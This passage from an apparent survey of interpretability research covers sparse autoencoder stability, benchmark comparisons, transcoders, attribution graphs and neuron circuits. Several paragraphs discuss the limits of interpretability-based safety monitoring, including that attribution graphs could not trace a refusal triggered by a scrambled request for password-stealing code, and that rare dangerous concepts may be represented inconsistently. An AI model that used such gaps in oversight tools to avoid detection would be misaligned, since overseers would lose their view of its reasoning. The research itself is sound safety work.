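The same work also tests an older unit. The researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the average activations in each layer of BERT, and compared them with probes on 100 randomly reset copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A random network still receives different vectors for "wonderful" and "dreadful", which a probe can use, so a layer that can't be distinguished from the random copies may still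 contain the information.

A probe for the latitude and longitude of places did better. In a small Pythia model, the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while random layers reduced it to 38%. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations ahead of the random ones. The model had learned something about geography beyond its word vectors, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

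Researchers don't need all of these checks when they are only looking for ideas, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work. Even when a null model shows that a finding depends on training, several incompatible explanations of the trained network may still fit equally well. Researchers have documented this problem for circuits.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so one check is to train it again from different ones. Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to changing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

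Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They matched the entries of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The shared portion was 42% for dictionaries of about 32,000 entries trained on an MLP layer of a small Pythia model, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run.

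The studies conflict partly because their methods differ. The earlier ones mostly used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs in those cases. They found less agreement with the newer TopK design, which rebuilds activations more accurately, and with larger dictionaries, so simply adding entries doesn't make separate runs converge on one list.

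Entries that appeared in only one run had lower readability scores on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained only the other dictionary would have missed it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined this in far more detail. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry had a close match in the other runs. The average was about 75%. Roughly 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. (These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the model and dictionary size were different, and only the decoder directions had to match.)

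Removing unstable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries to allow for their being active less often. The unstable entries also had more superficial descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable entries, and GPT-5 could guess from the description alone which group an entry belonged to with 88% accuracy.

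They also found that the unstable entries, taken together, covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, two dictionaries could each successfully cover the circle that represents days of the week with a few directions, placed at different angles. The dictionaries would have none of these directions in common, but both sets would lie in the plane containing the circle. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary concepts and 20 confined to a shared plane. Entries for the ordinary concepts recurred almost every time, while entries in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

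This makes a group of entries a better unit than any single entry in such regions, and Hu and colleagues cite the result as a reason to revisit the choice of unit after seeing what stays the same. The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to monitor a single entry. Unstable entries were active less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. If dangerous concepts are rare in ordinary text, as seems likely, they may be among those a dictionary represents least consistently.

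Repeat runs also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which readability scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although the entries could still get high readability scores.

### What changes with dictionary size

Feature splitting is the best-known effect of dictionary size. In Anthropic's one-layer model, for example, the base64 feature split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

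Absorption is a less obvious problem. A dictionary might have one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion". If their directions, g and l, are perpendicular and have length one, the word "lion" should activate both with strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. But if the lion entry rotates to point along g + l, it can rebuild the activation alone with strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The general entry then stays off for "lion", but its label still fits most of its examples, so the gap is easy to miss. An entry for deception could have similar gaps wherever a more specific entry had taken over.

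Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason separate runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training makes absorption worse, but in their experiments longer training made the runs agree more.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that a large enough dictionary might find a canonical set of units. They called a set canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (no unit could be broken down further).

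Leask and colleagues tested whether a dictionary was complete by adding entries from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an added entry reduced the reconstruction error, it contained something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the entry duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented. Entries whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was noticeably higher on text containing that phrase, so it had not represented the phrase through a combination of other entries.

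"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether dictionary entries can be split into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into entries including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries trained directly on the model.

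These results refute the idea that an autoencoder lists every feature exactly once at some dictionary size, at least for the two models studied. The evidence against atomicity is somewhat weaker than the evidence against completeness, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Some of the parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the entry for the Android operating system included Californian cities.

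Joshi and colleagues explain why the training method alone gives no reason to expect a unique solution. An autoencoder finds one sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but its loss does not rule out others that are equally good. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

### Dictionary features against simpler methods

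None of this would matter much to an engineer if dictionary features worked better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a named concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. The comparison covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries.

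The training set for each concept had 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test included deliberately difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 got 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer that never mentioned the concept got 0.

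Asking the model to include the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, a difference of means was among the best methods. Dictionary features were not competitive on either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering and was competitive on both.

The simpler methods used labelled examples, which the autoencoders did not need in training. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006 and a training set for one concept cost less than a cent, so avoiding labels saves very little money when somebody can already name the concept.

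Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment in March 2025. Probes built on dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including kinds that did not appear in the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe more widely that year and found no consistent advantage for dictionary features, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled data.

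Other benchmarks test whether researchers can change one fact without disturbing others. RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses entities with several attributes. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues ran, they take some of the model's internal values for "Tokyo" and insert them while it processes a sentence about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and at preserving the others. Huang and colleagues got their best results from a supervised method that learned a group of directions for each attribute, and concluded that researchers needed to look beyond single neurons.

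The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues in 2025, scores several kinds of unit on how well they isolate a variable in a model's computation. Supervised directions again did best. Dictionary features did no better than the plain coordinates of the model's hidden vectors, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. These are not the MLP neurons that researchers returned to in 2026, so the result does not show how MLP neurons would score.

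In the table, a dash marks a unit outside the comparison described here.

| Task | Neurons or plain coordinates | Directions | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a named concept (AxBench) | – | ReFT-r1 competitive with prompting and fine-tuning | Not competitive with the original labels |
| Detecting a named concept (AxBench) | – | Difference of means among the best | Not competitive |
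| Detecting new kinds of harmful request (Google DeepMind) | – | Ordinary probes did better | Did worse |
| Predicting a label from one entry (Korznikov and colleagues) | – | – | 0.70, and also 0.70 with a random decoder |
| Changing one attribute of an entity (RAVEL) | Behind the best supervised method | Supervised directions did best in the original study | 0.72–0.74 in the later tests, or 0.57–0.62 with a random decoder |
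| Isolating a variable in a computation (MIB) | About level with dictionary features | Supervised directions did best | No better than plain coordinates |

### Replies from the defenders of dictionaries

One reply is that AxBench tested the labels as much as the dictionaries. If an entry labelled "coffee" responds to the letters "coff", steering with it will fail, but the dictionary may have a good coffee entry elsewhere. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label the entries, and dictionary features then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. This is strong evidence that bad labels caused much of the original failure. But the method needs labelled data for each concept, as the simpler methods do, so it loses part of what made dictionaries attractive.

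Better training could also make dictionaries more repeatable. In experiments on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 12% of entries were unstable in a TopK autoencoder that explained 90% of the variance. A JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a threshold for each entry, explained as much variance with 4% unstable entries, though it needed slightly more active entries per token (93 instead of 80). They also pooled entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most. After brief retraining, it was more stable and rebuilt activations almost as well as before. Even with these methods, a dictionary could still combine the same two concepts in every run.

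The benchmarks also have weaknesses. AxBench uses a language model to judge steering and takes its concepts from automatic labels, some of which are wrong. Sparse probing can't separate trained decoder directions from random ones, so its scores are little evidence for or against a dictionary. Results also vary by task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which dictionary features offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. That task was narrow, and it was easy to see whether the intervention had worked.

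I expect the reply about discovery to last longest. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries are useful for finding unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones.

Computing a difference of means requires examples of the concept, so somebody must think of the concept first. An autoencoder can find a concept without anyone having to look for it, as happened with "make sure" in GPT-2. AxBench cannot measure this advantage because it starts from a list of named concepts.

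Concepts found with a dictionary still need to be checked. A dictionary trained on a network with random weights also yields readable entries, and a real concept may appear in one run but not the next. A researcher could use a dictionary to suggest a concept, collect fresh examples of it, and then test it with a simple probe or steering vector. Whether the dictionary is unique or complete matters little for this procedure, but it matters much more for concluding that a concept is absent.

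### Which claims from 2023 and 2024 survive

Most of the individual demonstrations still hold. Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge entry, for example, changed the model's behaviour, and that evidence doesn't depend on average readability scores or on whether another dictionary would contain the same entry. The finding that dictionary features are rated easier to describe than neurons in the same model also holds, but the random-network experiments have weakened the usual inference that readable entries must be concepts the model learned.

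The early reports of stability hold for smaller dictionaries of the older design but not for many larger, newer ones. The conjecture that a big enough dictionary would reveal the model's one true set of concepts has held up worst, since both the repeat runs and the stitching experiments are evidence against it. On practical value, the 2025 benchmarks gave little reason to revise Templeton and colleagues' own caution about their safety-related features.

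Older units rarely faced the same tests, so this record doesn't show that they are more reliable. After the early comparisons with random directions, most neuron studies had no such control. Probing researchers had known about random-network baselines for years, yet many published probes have been compared only with guessing. Neurons do have one advantage in repeat runs, since a trained model has a fixed list of them and researchers don't have to train a second network to find it. The equivalent test is to retrain the language model itself, as Donnelly and Roegiest did for the sentiment neuron, but that takes far more compute.

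## Tracing computations through learned units

A dictionary lists what a model represents at one point in its computation. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how the features in one layer produce those in the next, and since 2024 they have tried several ways of finding out. The best-known methods study a substitute model in which learned units replace the original's MLP layers. The resulting circuits are easier to read, but a circuit that describes the substitute correctly can still be wrong about the original.

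### Why dictionary features alone were not enough

Thousands of MLP neurons lie between a dictionary feature in one layer and a feature in the next. A typical feature is a combination of many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinearity. Suppose one neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two earlier features. When a is 0.5, a small rise in a has no effect if b is 0 but passes through in full if b is 1. The strength of a's effect on the neuron therefore depends on the prompt, and a later feature that draws on thousands of such neurons has no fixed connection to a.

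*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate the difficulty. Patching on one prompt might show that an earlier feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do. Averaging over many prompts gives the general effect but doesn't explain any particular answer.

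### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) accepted that the connections vary and estimated them on chosen prompts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. They then rewrote each activation as dictionary features plus an error node for the remainder, so the model still ran as before.

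Patching every feature separately would take far too many runs, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

effect of a ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_other − a)

Here m might be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" after "The teacher", and a_other is the feature's value after "The teachers". The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly between the feature's two values. This assumption was inaccurate in the earliest layers, so the paper averaged the gradient over ten points between those values.

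On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to reproduce half. This comparison overstates the dictionary's advantage. Each error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. The "neurons" also included coordinates of the residual stream, which nobody had a strong reason to expect to be readable. The circuit that Marks and colleagues drew and labelled, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and reproduced only 21% of the performance.

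"Sparse Feature Circuits" used these circuits to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. The classifier had been trained to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, and it relied heavily on gender. A person then read the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to predicting profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining. The method needed no examples that separated gender from profession.

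### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding a single activation. If T(x) is its prediction and zᵢ is the activation of its feature i, training minimises

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The transcoder can therefore take the MLP layer's place. If eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature i, its direct contribution to a later feature j at the same position is

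zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. Dictionary features lacked this separation. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features interpretable, so replacing the layer did not seem to make the units harder to interpret.

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to whole models in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With per-layer transcoders, a long chain of near-identical features may pass one concept along. A single cross-layer feature can replace that chain, which shortens the graph.

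Researchers used the transcoder in two ways. In the full replacement model, it replaces every MLP layer, and its errors build up. For an attribution graph, they run the original model on a single prompt and hold fixed its attention weights and the rescaling between layers. They also add back each of the transcoder's errors. These steps make the interactions between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which the graph shows as arrows.

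| Method | What it replaces | What it approximates | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuit | Nothing; it rewrites activations as features plus error | The effect of changing each feature | Stays in the circuit as error nodes |
| Transcoder | One MLP layer | The layer's output, given its input | Changes what later layers receive |
| Full cross-layer replacement | All MLP layers | Every MLP output | Builds up from layer to layer |
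| Attribution graph | All MLP layers, on one prompt with attention fixed | Every MLP output on that prompt | Added back as nodes with no explanation |

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the answer with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features.

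They computed the graph, pruned it to the most influential nodes, read the text that activated each remaining feature, and put features with similar roles into groups by hand. Simplified, the main route was:

1. "Dallas" activates a group of features about Texas.
2. "Capital" activates a group that makes the model name a capital.
3. The two groups together activate features that make it write "Austin".

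The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

To test this account, the researchers pushed the activations of groups of features below zero in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the capital-naming group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model continue with something other than a capital.

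The best test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the original prompt, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the second prompt's graph. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The result is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital.

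The swap is weaker evidence about how much of the normal answer comes through that route. Some swaps to places other than US states needed stronger steering, which carries its usual risks. Some of the agreement between features is also automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues held the model's values fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer had to match the graph. They acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's output.

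### How often the graphs worked

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the simplified diagrams show a small part of what the model does. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for a planned rhyme before the line began. The other half might have involved no planning, or the transcoder might have missed it.

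The errors were substantial. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku the figures were 21.7% and 235. With every MLP layer replaced, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on half the test prompts. (The prompts left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so this was a fairly hard test.)

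Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of each graph the features explained. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With per-layer transcoders, it scored 0.78 and 0.37, so cross-layer features mainly increased the share of influence that could be traced back to the prompt.

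Unusual text caused much worse failures. When a user asked for password-stealing code in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An attacker's prompt is likely to be unusual in this way, so the method is limited in the cases where a safety team would most want to use it.

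### What fixed attention leaves unexplained

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", which is how an induction head works. Researchers had explained this mechanism in tiny models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their own result might count as "a kind of regression".

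Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph linked "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

Researchers could explain attention by attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the position attended from and one at the position attended to. This soon becomes unwieldy, because 200 features at each position make 40,000 pairs. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by Kamath and colleagues (2025) added dictionaries for attention or the residual stream to the graphs. The follow-up extended the graphs to attention but did not find units for computations that several heads share.

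### Results on open models

Hanna and colleagues released free software that traces circuits in open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier public tools only handled models with up to 2 billion. Training the transcoders takes most of the computing power. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The paper's graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores look better than those in Anthropic's example, but they come from much smaller models and different prompts.

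A more informative replication used a task whose mechanism was already known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder trained on the same model. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers, the resulting model matched the original's next-token prediction 59% of the time.

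Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found features that favoured large numbers, but also several irregularities. One of the most influential features favoured years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The researchers selected all these features using a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, which may explain some of the irregularities. Still, neurons had already given a clear account of this task, and the learned units made the computation harder to understand.

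*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Hanna and Ameisen retested rhyme planning under two falsifiable conditions, which were stricter than the original tests. A planning feature had to predict the rhyme before the model wrote it and affect which word the model wrote.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the substitute model by dividing the original model's own weights into pieces. The first version needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more reliable version that needed less compute, but still tested it on very small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

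They wrote each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c reads the direction v_c from its input and writes the direction u_c, and Δ holds any remainder. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token, and the others must be removable, fully or partly, in any combination. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method has to count both as used. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

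The decomposition had about 10,000 working pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. Allowing the method more pieces hardly changed the number it used, whereas transcoders filled larger dictionaries with narrower features. A language model rated the pieces about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features.

With just the pieces that mattered switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the method and transcoders on the same objectives, the method no longer had a better trade-off between accuracy and number of units.

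Their analysis of "The princess lost her crown" is a warning for all circuit research. They looked for the parts of the model responsible for "her". At first they required only that these parts produce the word by themselves, then also that they still produce it despite a harmful mixture of the remaining parts.

| Version of the model | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" using only these | Probability with a harmful mixture of the rest |
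|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 0.586 | – |
| Small graph | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Large graph | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to read. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. The graph also predicts "her" more confidently than the original model, because it leaves out the pathways that favour other words and whatever limits those pathways. Most earlier circuit searches used tests more like the easier one, so their circuits may have the same gaps. 150 is not a true count either, because a longer adversarial search broke the whole decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require, since a thorough search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice.

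They also edited the model by hand, changing one piece's output so that the model's emoticons had a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Training models with few connections

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains a model to be easier to trace. Most of its weights are zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest versions, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers then removed every part of the model that a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance.

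One task was to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The circuit consists of the model's own parts, so researchers can follow these steps without freezing attention or adding back errors.

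Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model's circuit is also weak evidence about how an ordinary model does the same task, just as the neurons in a retrained image network are weak evidence about those in the old one. The researchers did link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but those results were preliminary.

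### What became of the circuits made of heads

The newer methods recovered some of the earlier results. Bushnaq and colleagues found the familiar attention to the previous token, but in their model a single pair of weight pieces produced it across several heads, rather than one head producing it alone. Removing that pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in all of those heads. Earlier work with parameter decomposition also recovered induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial induction task. Marks and colleagues' results on subject–verb agreement matched a 2021 study in which circuits overlapped more for some sentence structures than for others.

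None of the case studies in Anthropic's two papers re-derives the indirect-object circuit. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to it because several of its heads work by steering other heads' attention away from the repeated name. Since the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they could show that the model copied "Mary" but not why it didn't copy "John".

The two kinds of circuit also differ in scope. The indirect-object circuit covers a family of similar sentences, while an attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A researcher has to decide to treat different features as one group before saying that two prompts use the same mechanism.

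The substitute model behind an attribution graph always gives the original model's exact output on its prompt, because the researchers add back every error. It therefore can't fail the faithfulness test used on the indirect-object circuit, so researchers instead disturb both models in the same way and compare the results. One layer after the disturbance, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects eventually became very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries.

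The shorter paths produced by cross-layer transcoders can also mislead by leaving out steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen chain into features in the first layer, so this exchange disappeared from the graph. If the original model works that way, the graph is easier to read because it omits part of the mechanism. Tracing through the model's own MLP neurons, as Arora and colleagues did in 2026, avoids this particular risk.

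## New experiments on neurons in current language models

Researchers can trace a computation through MLP neurons without a substitute model, because the neurons' activations determine each MLP layer's output. The usual objections were that neurons are uninterpretable and that a circuit made of them would be too large to study, but most of the evidence for both came from models with simpler neurons than current models have.

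### How a gated neuron works

A neuron in GPT-2 has one set of input weights. In Llama, Qwen and many other current models it has two, in a design called SwiGLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the vector entering the MLP layer, g holds the gate weights, and u holds the up weights. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. When g · x is well above zero, the gate is open and SiLU returns g · x almost unchanged. When g · x is negative, the gate is nearly closed and SiLU returns a number between 0 and about −0.28.

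| Gate input | Up input | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | w, strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | The opposite of w, strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | The opposite of w, weakly |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | w, weakly |

One neuron can therefore have two strong and opposite effects. Researchers now look separately at its strongest positive and strongest negative activations, which Cammarata calls its poles. Looking only at the highest activations, as most researchers did before, misses the negative pole. Negative values can matter in older designs too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a group of neurons that help the model, particularly with grammar, when the input to their nonlinearity is negative.

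The other change is to examine what a neuron outputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by comparing their input weights with their output weights. If the two point the same way, for example, the neuron strengthens whatever it detects.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose output explains a puzzling set of inputs. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it does this by adding −w. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

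### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In 2024, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of a small model's performance on subject–verb agreement, but fewer than 100 dictionary nodes to reproduce most of it. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four kinds of sentence, and closed the gap by changing the method in two ways.

First, they treated the MLP activations before W₂ as the neurons. Earlier circuit studies had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Those outputs are in the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

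The second change was in how they ranked the neurons. Marks and colleagues had averaged gradients over several points between a unit's values on two prompts, a method called integrated gradients. It is slow, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used relevance patching, or RelP, which holds fixed the parts of the model that make it nonlinear on a given prompt: the attention weights, the rescaling between layers and the factor 1 / (1 + e^−z) inside SiLU. A neuron's score is then

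score = (change in activation between the prompts) × (gradient with those parts fixed)

Gated neurons need one further correction because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives each one credit for all 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient at every multiplication brings the total back to 6.

With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and switching off just those neurons removed nearly all of it. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients had used ten. Holding parts of the model fixed affected only how neurons were ranked, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

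This is strong evidence against the belief that neuron circuits must be large, at least for this task. But the result is narrower than "subject–verb agreement" suggests. The researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average over similar sentences, so the 200 neurons only have to account for the choice between "is" and "are", much as the indirect-object circuit only had to account for the choice between two names. The dictionary features also came from autoencoders trained on layer outputs and the residual stream, not on the MLP activations themselves, so a better-matched dictionary might have done better.

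A small number of neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among their top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the performance.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment that Lindsey and colleagues had run on Claude 3.5 Haiku. RelP selected 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. A single neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state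 on most of 50 similar questions.

Two different models and methods gave matching groups, which is impressive, but the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and their diagram omits 234 of the neurons. Some of the 23 they chose also fit their groups loosely. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably full circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. One response is to search for sets of neurons that support the same behaviour across tasks, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does.

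### Cammarata's audit and its critics

A circuit study examines only the neurons that matter to one task. Cammarata tried to describe neurons in general, starting with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many of these also respond to a few related things. Around 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He contrasts this with a 2023 OpenAI project he started, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

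The estimate applies to each pole separately. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and in many of those the two jobs would differ. A researcher who wants to remove a neuron needs to know what both poles do.

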